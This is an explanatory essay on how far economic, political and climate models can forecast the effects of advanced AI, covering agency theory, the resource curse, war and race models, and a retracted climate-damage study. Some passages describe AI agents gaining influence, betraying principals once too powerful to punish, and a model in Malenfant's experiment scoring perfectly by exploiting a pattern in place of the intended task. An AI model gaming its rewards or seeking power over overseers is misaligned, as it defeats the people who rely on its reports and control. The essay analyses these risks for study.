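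*Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* raises the problem that each added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable, even when the theories behind it are sound. In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson replies to the political scientist Henry Farrell, who doubted that social science can make such predictions. Hanson says that his scenario is a central guess with wide uncertainty around it, and compares it to forecasting the climate instead of the weather. Climate forecasters, however, can count on physics staying the same while the atmosphere changes, and Hanson's critics doubt that economics will stay the same in this way.

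### Where the hard work lies

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued against applying existing economic theory to advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) An economic model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit argues that solving the equations is fairly easy, but choosing what the numbers stand for is hard. For example, economists usually separate capital, which people own and manufacture, from labour, which learns and makes decisions, but advanced AI could be both. Models also tend to assume that only humans consume, that people's preferences are fairly stable and their own, and that the state enforces property rights.

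Kulveit calculates that if an analysis relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right and each able to flip the result, it holds in only 0.6 percent of cases. The arithmetic is correct if the assumptions are independent and each can overturn the conclusion, but as one commenter on the essay pointed out, most assumptions can't overturn every conclusion. The commenter asked for a model whose conclusion fails once AIs become consumers or influence what people want, and noted that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share seem unaffected.

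Kulveit named two works, Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity and an essay by the economist Philip Trammell on capital in the next century, and linked to an AI model's critiques of both. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at around 1 in 1,000 for Acemoglu and 1 in 100 for Trammell. This doesn't meet the challenge, because an unlikely assumption can still lead to a true conclusion. The main objection to Acemoglu's estimate is also unrelated to who consumes; it is that the estimate understates what AI will do. The commenter was also right about growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that fully automating production robustly raises growth and lowers the labour share, and machines that build more machines would have this effect whoever they worked for.

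There are better answers to the commenter, including one from Kulveit's own essay.

### When workers can be copied

Economists often reassure people about automation with the theory of comparative advantage, under which two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a clerk can process 10 insurance claims or answer 5 calls in an hour, and an AI program can process 1,000 claims or answer 50 calls. If the number of programs is fixed, a program leaves 20 claims unprocessed for each call it answers. By answering five calls, the clerk therefore lets the programs process up to 100 more claims, ten times what the clerk could process directly.

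Now suppose anyone can start another copy of the program for $1 an hour. Each copy answers 50 calls an hour, so a call costs 2 cents, and nobody will pay the clerk more than 10 cents an hour. The clerk should still answer calls rather than process claims, so the theorem still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn a decent living from trade. If supervising a clerk costs more than 10 cents an hour, nobody will hire one.

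This result depends largely on the $1 figure. Restrepo (2025) derives a similar result for an economy where computers can do all valuable work, with wages approaching the value of the computing power needed to replace a person. If computing is scarce and has better uses, that could be a good wage, even as labour's share of a fast-growing economy falls towards zero.

### When AI consumes, shops and owns

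Commenters on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* discussed whether AIs can be consumers. One argued that an economy needs final consumers, who want things for their own sake and not to make money later. The post's author replied that an AI could want to cure cancer or build rockets, and that spending on rockets keeps an economy going as well as spending on films does. The author thought any remaining distinction was a matter of accounting. A slave's food counts as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor, but if the slave becomes a servant and eats the same food, it counts as consumption and GDP rises, although nothing real has changed.

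That reply is right about forecasts of output, but not about conclusions on human welfare. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than normal ones, and buyers cannot perfectly tell the two apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, the whole economy consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The first welfare theorem, a central result of economics under which competitive markets waste nothing, therefore fails in this model. This is an example of the failed conclusion the commenter had asked for, although it depends on buyers never learning to detect mutants and the government doing nothing about them.

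AI that shops on people's behalf does milder damage. Hadfield and Koh explain that an AI's mistakes about what its user wants wouldn't affect market prices if there are many buyers and the mistakes are independent and average out. If millions of people use the same few models, the mistakes will probably be similar, and prices will no longer reflect what people want. This weakens the usual case for markets, but it doesn't always leave consumers worse off. In a model by Dai and Koh, the distortions lower prices, and consumers can be better off even after counting the bad purchases.

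The problem is deeper if AI changes what people want. Kulveit compares adults dealing with a much more capable AI to five-year-olds with their parents, who can easily reshape a child's wishes. Economists could still predict what people will buy, but they usually consider people better off when they get more of what they prefer, and that standard loses its meaning when the seller has chosen the preferences.

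Property rights matter most to the forecast that people will live comfortably on their investments. Hanson expects ems to respect human property because ems would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that about a hundred generations of ems would pass in a human year, so a 0.5 percent risk of expropriation per generation would compound to about 40 percent a year. He invented the 0.5 percent figure, and also thought docile ems would pose no threat. Growth would continue after an expropriation, but humans would no longer benefit from it.

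Who owns the AI can change a conclusion even when every owner is human. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a country whose residents own the AI with one that pays foreign owners for it. In the first, progressive taxes and wealth taxes can spread the gains. In the second, the profit goes abroad as licence fees that a tax on residents' wealth can't reach, so the government has to tax the AI company's local sales or the payments going abroad. This is one simulation with many assumed quantities, but the result probably doesn't depend on most of them because the mechanism is simple.

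AI can also change how competitors behave. Suppose two firms earn 3 each if both keep prices high and 1 each if both cut them, while a firm that cuts alone earns 5. If they meet only once, theory predicts that both will cut. But AI agents may be able to read each other's code. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Tennenholtz in which each side submits a program. If both programs keep prices high only when facing an exact copy of themselves, a firm that switches to price-cutting code gets 1 instead of 3, so neither switches. Theory now predicts that prices stay high and customers pay more. The method of looking for choices that nobody wants to change still works if the economist describes the players correctly.

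### Paying for effort that nobody can see

The principal-agent literature is about how one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to act in the principal's interest. Suppose a task is worth $100 to an employer if it succeeds. Hard work costs the agent the equivalent of $10 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Slacking costs nothing and succeeds 40 percent of the time. An employer who could watch the agent would pay $10 for hard work and keep $70 on average.

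If the employer can see only the result, it has to offer a bonus for success. The agent will work hard if

0.8 × bonus − 10 ≥ 0.4 × bonus

so the bonus must be at least $25. The agent then receives $20 on average, of which $10 covers the effort and $10 is an agency rent, a gain the agent gets only because nobody can see the effort. The table shows what happens when slacking succeeds more often, which makes results a worse sign of effort.

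| Success rate when slacking | Bonus needed | Employer keeps, with bonus | Employer keeps, without bonus | Rent under the employer's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $25 | $60 | $40 | $10 |
| 50% | $33 | $53 | $50 | $17 |
| 60% | $50 | $40 | $60 | $0 |

The rent rises and then disappears in the last row, where the employer does better to let the agent slack. It would also disappear in the first row if the agent could pay $10 in advance for the job.

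The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a future in which AIs become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, some seek influence for its own sake, and people gradually lose control. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* objects that this does not fit the research on agency, which finds that agents are harder to manage when they can hide more or coordinate more easily, but not when they are smarter. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest rents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers, and he puts the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

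Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents, and he said it did not (*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, 2020). Ordinary rents could be enough, because AIs could save them. Suppose AIs own 1 percent of all capital, and their capital grows by 10 percent a year while people's grows by 2 percent. After about 61 years the AIs own half of all capital, even though people's capital has more than tripled. Agency models can help estimate how much the AIs earn, but they don't cover what the AIs later do with their wealth. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who spends honest wages on a gun and shoots the employer, which is very bad for the employer but isn't a rent.

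They also considered sudden accidents, in which an AI does something catastrophic that its owner never imagined. In the example above, add a third option that takes the agent no effort, always looks like success, and does $1,000 of damage later. The agent prefers it because $25 for no effort is better than $10 after effort. An employer who knew about this option would never offer the bonus, but one who didn't would lose heavily. This reverses the standard conclusion that a principal can't expect to lose by hiring, but only because the modeller assumed the employer didn't know about the third option. Carlier and Davidson therefore think that adding such ignorance to models would teach us little about how likely an accident is.

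Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also warned that results in this field change sharply with small changes in assumptions, as the rent in the table does, and that nearly all models assume a court will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong had already argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents betray their principals when they can escape punishment. Carlier and Davidson were less worried about enforcement, because they expected people to stop using AIs that broke their agreements. That seems optimistic if the AIs behave well until they are too powerful to punish.

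Hanson replied in the comments that critics could accuse any theory in any field of relying on unproven, sensitive assumptions. He added that ordinary employers are also unaware of many things their staff might do, so anyone who thinks this matters should build the models. He is right that the general complaint is too easy to make, but Carlier and Davidson's specific one holds up. Modest rents in a model where the principal has a complete list of the agent's options are not evidence about an AI that finds options nobody listed. The literature also can't show that a wide gap in intelligence is harmless if almost nobody has modelled one. It neither refutes nor supports Christiano's forecast.

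### Testing agency theory on AI agents

Agency theory applies best to AI when the agent is really a company selling an AI service. Customers often pay for AI by the token, a small unit of text, and cannot see how much computing the task needed or which model did it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) works out what share of the result's value the customer should pay instead, much as an economist would for a sales agent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies contract theory to the AI itself, arguing that an AI's instructions resemble a contract because neither can cover every situation. But paying the AI might not motivate it, because a contract is an incentive only if the agent can act on it, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out.

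*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether AI models respond to incentives as the theory predicts. A model could answer its own question for 0.35 points, or give up those points, plus a fee, to find a danger hidden in a partner's task and warn the partner. The warning earned the team 1 point, and the model received a share of it. A purely self-interested agent should help only if its share is larger than 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, for example, its share must be more than 45 percent.

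GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched very close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly, but when it made this one choice in isolation, it helped in 97.9 percent of the cases where helping left it worse off. Its apparent generosity, which the theory doesn't account for, didn't carry over to the whole game with a partner. There, it investigated in only 5.6 percent of rounds at a fee of 0.15, although investigating was worthwhile for the pair at any fee below 0.30. An economist who had measured its preferences in one version of the game would have predicted the wrong behaviour in the other.

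Malenfant also used a program to rewrite the models' instructions to raise their scores. This raised the success rate of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, from 22.2 to 100 percent, but the share of decisions in which it investigated fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. It had learned that the dangerous option was always the most attractive-looking one. Its success rate fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. An employer who paid only for results would therefore have paid Muse in full until the pattern changed.

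## What can political science say about AI, and how firm are its findings?

Citizens and their government are also a principal and an agent, since citizens can't watch most of what the government does. One old explanation of why governments listen anyway is that they need their citizens' taxes. A newer theory holds that states sometimes go to war because they can't trust each other's promises about the future. People who forecast AI's political effects rely heavily on both ideas. Decades of data, mostly from oil-producing countries, support the tax explanation, but the theory of war is mainly a mathematical model.

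### Governments that live on oil

A government that gets its money from oil may have less reason to answer to its people. Political scientists call this the political resource curse, and they call such countries rentier states. Until 2001 the evidence came mostly from case studies of the Middle East. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, took three possible mechanisms from that work and tested them with statistics:

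- Oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support with jobs and subsidies, and keep independent groups from forming.
- It pays for soldiers and police.
- Growth that comes from oil does not bring the education and specialised jobs that help people elsewhere to organise.

Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and a democracy scale from 0 to 10. After adjusting for income, religion and each country's score five years earlier, he estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points because of it. Metal exports had a similar effect but food exports did not, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and brings the state little money. The estimated loss was much larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if average income was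 $800, and by 0.16 if it was $8,000.

The evidence on mechanisms was weaker. When Ross controlled for the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent, so low taxes may explain that part of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also weakened when he measured taxes two or three years before democracy instead of one.

A bigger problem, reported in a footnote, is that the effect of oil stopped being significant when Ross used fixed effects. This method gives each country its own baseline, so that only changes within a country count. Without it, a researcher comparing Saudi Arabia with Costa Rica could attribute any lasting difference between them to oil, even though Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when prospectors found its oil.

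### The same data with a break in 1980

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only 8 became less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Their main regression, on 163 countries, even showed a small positive effect of oil on democracy.

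In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data but let the effect of oil change around 1980. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies controlled most of the oil in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the industry or forced new contracts on the companies. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil protects rulers only when the money reaches them, there should be little sign of a curse before the 1970s.

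The yearly chance of a transition to democracy fits this account:

| Oil produced per person | 1940–80 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| $100 or more | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| $500 or more | 1.90% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil would have a 53 percent chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years, compared with 27 percent for one with at least $100 of oil per person.

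Andersen and Ross also found that the count of 53 countries was flawed because it included only countries with resources. Many of them became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster. Because the count leaves out those countries, it can't show whether resource wealth helped or harmed democracy.

This reply is good but has weak points. Andersen and Ross chose the break after seeing the results from a single long series, and the size of the effect depends on the year they pick. A large rise in oil income (one standard deviation) lowers democracy by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Even with the best-fitting year, oil accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused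 the change. Other things happened around 1980, including a wave of democratisation that may have bypassed the Gulf monarchies for reasons unrelated to oil.

### Does the curse hold up?

Researchers usually drop a country-year if any number is missing, and dictatorships publish fewer numbers. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, found that this practice discarded an average of 42 percent of the usable cases in a group of prominent studies. He instead filled each gap with several plausible values and carried the uncertainty through to the results. With the gaps filled, the rival studies, including Haber and Menaldo's, all showed a resource curse, but only since the nationalisations. The method depends on a country's published figures being a decent guide to its missing ones, which is doubtful for the most secretive governments.

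*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) also tested the link, using 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Like the count of 53, this count is flawed because democracy was spreading anyway. A better measure is the rise in democracy relative to the trend among all 36 countries, which was about 9 percentage points after 15 years. The rise was 13 points for countries whose production peaked after 1980 and 8 points, not statistically significant, for those that peaked earlier. With only 22 and 14 countries in the two groups, the difference is weak evidence that anything changed in 1980.

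The most serious challenge comes from Smith and Waldner, who argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is almost entirely limited to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They see survivorship bias in the small states on its eastern shore. If oil helped these monarchies survive as separate countries, researchers will find oil and monarchy together there even if oil never kept a country from becoming a democracy. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no curse, and they think oil may have helped new democracies last in some other regions. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while producing a lot of oil. Ross had anticipated part of this objection in 2001, when he separated out the Arabian Peninsula and found that the effect of oil fell by about 60 percent but remained significant.

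Guyana shows how easily observers can blame oil for older problems. ExxonMobil found huge deposits there in 2015, and in 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, trace the crisis to winner-take-all politics in an ethnically divided country. In 2014, before the discovery, a president from the other main party had suspended parliament to escape a no-confidence vote. Guyana is only one country in the first years of its oil boom, so it can't settle the general question.

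Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, judge that the field is "perhaps further from a consensus" than it was a decade or more earlier. The best-supported claim is the narrow one that oil money held by authoritarian governments has probably helped them stay in power since about 1980. Whether oil brings down democracies is less clear. Andersen and Ross cite studies that find no average effect on democracies, while Lall's reanalysis suggests that oil and other non-tax revenue destabilises them.

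### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the rentier argument to states that no longer need workers. In their account, governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: they produce taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. AI that does everyone's job would remove the first reason, and if it also did the work of soldiers, police and officials, it would weaken the second. Drago and Laine expect the result to be worse than in oil states, because AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out, and because oil states still need some people to run them.

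*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could gradually lose influence over the main systems of society through ordinary incentives, without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. The rentier argument describes how people might lose influence over one of those systems, the state. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

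The oil evidence bears on the argument in several ways, starting with timing. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, and note that oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's revenue. In the most extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls to 45 percent by 2030. If a government taxed all income at the same rate, workers would still supply 45 percent of the revenue. AI would therefore have to replace far more labour than it does even in that scenario before a government depended on it as much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil.

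Who collects the profits also matters. If AI companies keep most of them, AI would resemble the oil industry before nationalisation, a period in which Andersen and Ross find no curse. The companies might then gain political power, but the oil regressions do not measure that danger. A country that only buys AI from abroad could lose its tax base without gaining any rent.

The risk differs between the two leading AI powers, the United States, a rich and long-established democracy, and China, which is already authoritarian. The best-supported finding suggests that AI revenue could help the Chinese government last, but it gives much less reason to expect American democracy to fall. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse. They cite Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* as evidence that countries with fairly strong democracies before they found oil escaped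 the harm, and they give Norway as an example.

This assumes that AI would affect politics about as strongly as oil does, but its effect might be stronger. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per person, but Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute generous welfare in such states to rulers' fear of revolt. If that is right, a ruler with automated police might have no reason to be generous, and the outcome could be worse than in any oil state. Regressions on oil states can't estimate how much worse, because every ruler in the data needed human soldiers.

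So the case for an intelligence curse depends mainly on whether its reasoning about incentives is sound. The oil statistics add only modest support, and they don't show how likely the curse is. Drago and Laine regard it as the default outcome. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, who doesn't rely on oil data, also argues that AI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) he calls this a "tail risk", meaning something unlikely but very bad.

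### Attacking while still ahead

War wastes lives and money, so there is usually some division of what is at stake that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise to stay moderate. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

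Suppose states A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight, the winner takes that day's prize and any later one, and the war reduces each side's total by 0.1. A would win a war today with probability 0.8, but B is growing so quickly that A's chance tomorrow will be only 0.1.

If A fights now, it expects 0.8 of both prizes, minus the cost:

0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5

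If A keeps the peace, B can offer A all of today's prize, worth 1. But tomorrow B could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so B will give up at most 0.2 of tomorrow's prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, which is less than A expects from attacking now, so A attacks.

The war leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. On average, A ends up with 1.5 and B with 0.3. If B instead gave A all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's, A would have 1.6 and B would have 0.4. But A has no reason to believe the promise of 0.6, because tomorrow B can get 0.8 by threatening war.

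| A's chance of winning tomorrow | Cost of war to each side | A's value of fighting now | Most that peace can give A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace is possible |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace is possible |

With a cost of 0.1, the tipping point is a chance of 0.4 tomorrow. In this model, decline causes war only if it is large and fast compared with what B can hand over today.

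Advanced AI could produce such a decline. Suppose A has the stronger armed forces, but B is close to building AI that could find A's submarines, disable its communications and design better weapons within a few years. A might sabotage or bomb B's data centres while it still can. According to the theory, slower progress, sharing the technology or agreeing on limits that A can check would make an attack less likely, because each raises A's chance of winning a later war. The prospect of a more destructive war also makes an attack less likely, as the last row shows, so nuclear weapons may keep the peace unless AI makes them useless.

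The theory gives a condition for war, but estimating the probability of war requires numbers from outside the theory. A forecaster might give a 20 percent chance that AI shifts power enough to meet the condition, and a 50 percent chance that A's leaders would then notice in time and be willing to attack. Multiplying these gives a 10 percent chance of war by this route, but both inputs are guesses about technology and leaders. War can also break out when the condition isn't met. In another of Fearon's explanations, states have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff, so both sides may expect to do well in a war.

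### Racing and cutting corners

A race can be dangerous even if nobody attacks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A disaster is worth nothing to anyone, and the more hostile a team is towards a rival, the less it values that rival's safe success.

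In one example, two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If each team cares only about winning, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3. Above that, the other team could win by cutting its own safety, and would do so because it prefers a risky victory to none. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. If each team instead values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

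Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more hostility can each increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. In the shifting-power model, A needs to see what B is doing before it can trust a limit on AI. The first result concerns information about how skilled a rival is, while the second concerns information about whether it has kept an agreement. Somebody who asked only whether transparency is good would therefore get opposite answers from the two models. The race model also assumes that more safety always means less speed and that no government can step in, which rules out much of what people might do about a race.

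### Learning from a handful of cases

Historical cases could help supply the missing probabilities, but there are few. The closest precedent for a temporary lead in a decisive technology is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. American leaders knew the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb, but did not attack.

The shifting-power model can account for this too easily. The United States had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and many American officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. The Americans could also expect to deter an attack after the monopoly ended. Any of these might have been enough to keep the peace, as might a simple unwillingness to start another war, and one case cannot show which explanation is right. The answer matters a great deal for AI. If the small arsenal was the reason, a country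 with an overwhelming lead in AI might act differently.

Adding cases also raises the problem of which ones to include. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison listed 16 occasions over five centuries when a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them, or 75 percent, ended in war. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 50 to 90 percent even if the 16 were a random sample, which they weren't. Only two of the cases come from the nuclear age, and neither led to war. A forecaster can start from 75 percent or from zero, depending on whether the older cases seem relevant to a world with nuclear weapons.

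No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but this is limited evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 3.6 percent every year, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of going that long without nuclear war, so the record alone rules out only higher risks with much confidence. A risk of 3.6 percent a year would make nuclear war 84 percent likely within the next 50 years. Anyone who believes the risk is far lower needs a reason other than this record.

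Cases are more useful for identifying the conditions that made restraint possible, which we can then look for in AI. Nuclear arms control worked partly because satellites could count missile silos and inspectors could measure stocks of uranium and plutonium. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide, but a finished AI model is much easier, since anyone who obtains the files can copy them. The nuclear precedent is therefore more encouraging for agreements about building data centres than for agreements about what people do with existing models.

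## How have models fared when used far beyond their data?

Nuclear weapons are a precedent for AI as a technology, and there are also precedents for the problem of forecasting a change larger than any in the data. Climate economists estimate what several degrees of warming would cost, although no modern economy has existed in such a climate. Other economists have fitted curves to thousands of years of economic growth and extended them into this century, and some people use the result to argue that AI could cause explosive growth.

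### What would six degrees of warming cost?

An integrated assessment model joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The economy emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming reduces output. The modeller looks for the policy with the lowest total cost. Economists also use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more ton of emissions.

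A damage function converts warming into lost economic output. In the best-known model, DICE, by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, the loss rises roughly with the square of the warming. According to an article from the Cato Institute, Nordhaus and colleagues built this curve by adding up separate estimates of the damage to particular sectors and regions, rather than by fitting it to past temperatures and output.

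In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), the economist Martin Weitzman kept a curve of Nordhaus's kind and added one term. If T is the warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times, the share of output that remains is

Nordhaus: 1 ÷ (1 + (T/20.46)²)

Weitzman: 1 ÷ (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

| Warming | Output lost, Nordhaus | Output lost, Weitzman |
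|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

The world has warmed by roughly 1.5 degrees so far. At that level the two functions differ by less than 0.01 percent of output, far too little to detect, so measuring today's damage would not help anyone choose between them. Weitzman had no data for 6 degrees either, and he chose the extra term so that output would halve at 6 degrees and fall by 99 percent at 12.

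The choice of function affects policy even if extreme warming is unlikely. If there is a 95 percent chance of 2 degrees of warming and a 5 percent chance of 6, the expected loss is 1.3 percent of output with Nordhaus's function and nearly 3.5 percent with Weitzman's. Most of the second figure comes from the 6-degree case.

The economist Robert Pindyck considers this a fatal problem. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called the models "close to useless" for analysing policy, because their damage functions have no basis in theory or data and the models can't show how likely a catastrophe is. Modellers often deal with uncertainty by running a model thousands of times with random values for each parameter. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), Pindyck objects that economists don't know the correct equations either. The example above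 supports him. Varying Nordhaus's coefficient from half to double its value gives losses of 4 to 15 percent at 6 degrees, so no number of runs within that range would produce a loss near 50 percent.

Defenders such as the energy economist John Weyant accept that the uncertainty is large, but want modellers to handle and report it better. A government that sets a carbon tax has to put a value on the damage, and a model at least lets other people see the assumption and dispute it, as Weitzman did. Pindyck would rely on a panel of experts instead, but they have no data for 6 degrees of warming either. This defence justifies using the models to compare assumptions, but not treating one model's carbon price as a measurement. *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling* (Chang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) still lists uncertainty and long-term economic effects among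 the field's critical challenges.

### One country's data

Newer studies estimate damage by comparing how economies grew in hotter and cooler years. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published the most prominent one in *Nature* in April 2024. They used data on regions within countries, included daily swings in the weather, and let each change affect growth for up to ten years. They projected that by mid-century world income would be 19 percent lower than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. With high emissions, the loss would reach 62 percent by 2100, about three times earlier estimates.

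Solomon Hsiang, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan repeated the analysis, leaving out one country at a time. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19 to 6 percent for 2050 and from 62 to 23 percent for 2100, while leaving out any other country barely changed the result. In the dataset, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90 percent in 2000, but in World Bank figures its largest annual fall in four decades was 0.2 percent.

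Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the cause was a conversion error. Someone had converted the figures for 1995–99 at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices, so output seemed to collapse when the data switched to another source in 2000. One such error can outweigh a lot of good data. If 99 regions lose nothing in a warm year and an error makes one appear to lose 90 percent of its output, the average loss will appear to be 0.9 percent.

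A second critique was that the data held less information than they seemed to. Dividing each country into about 20 regions gives many more observations, but Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found that the unexplained part of growth had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. If the weather were also identical across a country, 20 such regions would hold only as much information as about 1.5 independent ones (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.65)). Weather does vary within countries, so the true loss is smaller, but Kotz and colleagues had allowed for no correlation between regions. When Schötz corrected for it, average temperature had no statistically significant effect on growth, and the first year in which the effects of high and low emissions could be told apart moved from 2049 to after 2100. The damage may still be large, but these data are too weak to measure it.

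Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek figures, removed growth rates that spanned a change of source, added a control for curved trends in the economic data, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their mid-century estimate fell from 19 to 17 percent, and its likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. Hsiang objected that scientists shouldn't change an experiment's set-up to get the answer they want. Each change responded to a criticism, and there is no evidence of bad faith. But the new estimate is weak confirmation of the old one, because Kotz and colleagues knew the old answer when they chose the new method. The original method without Uzbekistan gives 6 percent, so the new result probably depends heavily on the added controls.

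The 500-kilometre limit is also doubtful. The authors told Retraction Watch (2025) that correlations "decayed with distance". Schötz found that regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart had an average correlation of 0.66, as high as for close neighbours. Distant regions of different countries had almost none. The average correlation therefore falls with distance because most distant pairs are in different countries, rather than because of distance itself.

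On 3 December 2025 the authors retracted the paper, agreeing that the changes were "too substantial for a correction". By then the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had built the paper's damage function into the climate scenarios its members use to assess risks. NGFS (2024) announced the change only seven months after the paper's publication and reported that projected losses had risen significantly as a result. After the retraction, NGFS (2025) had to list the affected results, which included every output on physical damage from one of its economic models. The US government and the World Bank had also used the analysis or its data for financial planning.

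The forecasts were for 2050 and 2100, so nobody could have waited to find the error by comparing them with what happened. The size of the result was a reason to doubt it, and one of *Nature*'s reviewers had admitted to having "a hard time in believing the results" before approving the paper.

Some economists reply, as in EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, that arguing about the exact figure does not remove the threat. That is right about the direction of the effect, but the central banks wanted to know its size. To support cutting emissions, Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts yearly damage in the middle of the century at five times the cost of limiting warming to 2 degrees. If the true loss is 6 percent instead of 17 and the dollar figure shrinks in proportion, the damage is still about 1.8 times the cost.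 But the original analysis found little difference between high and low emissions before 2049, so cutting emissions would prevent little of that damage. The benefits would come later, when the estimates are least reliable.

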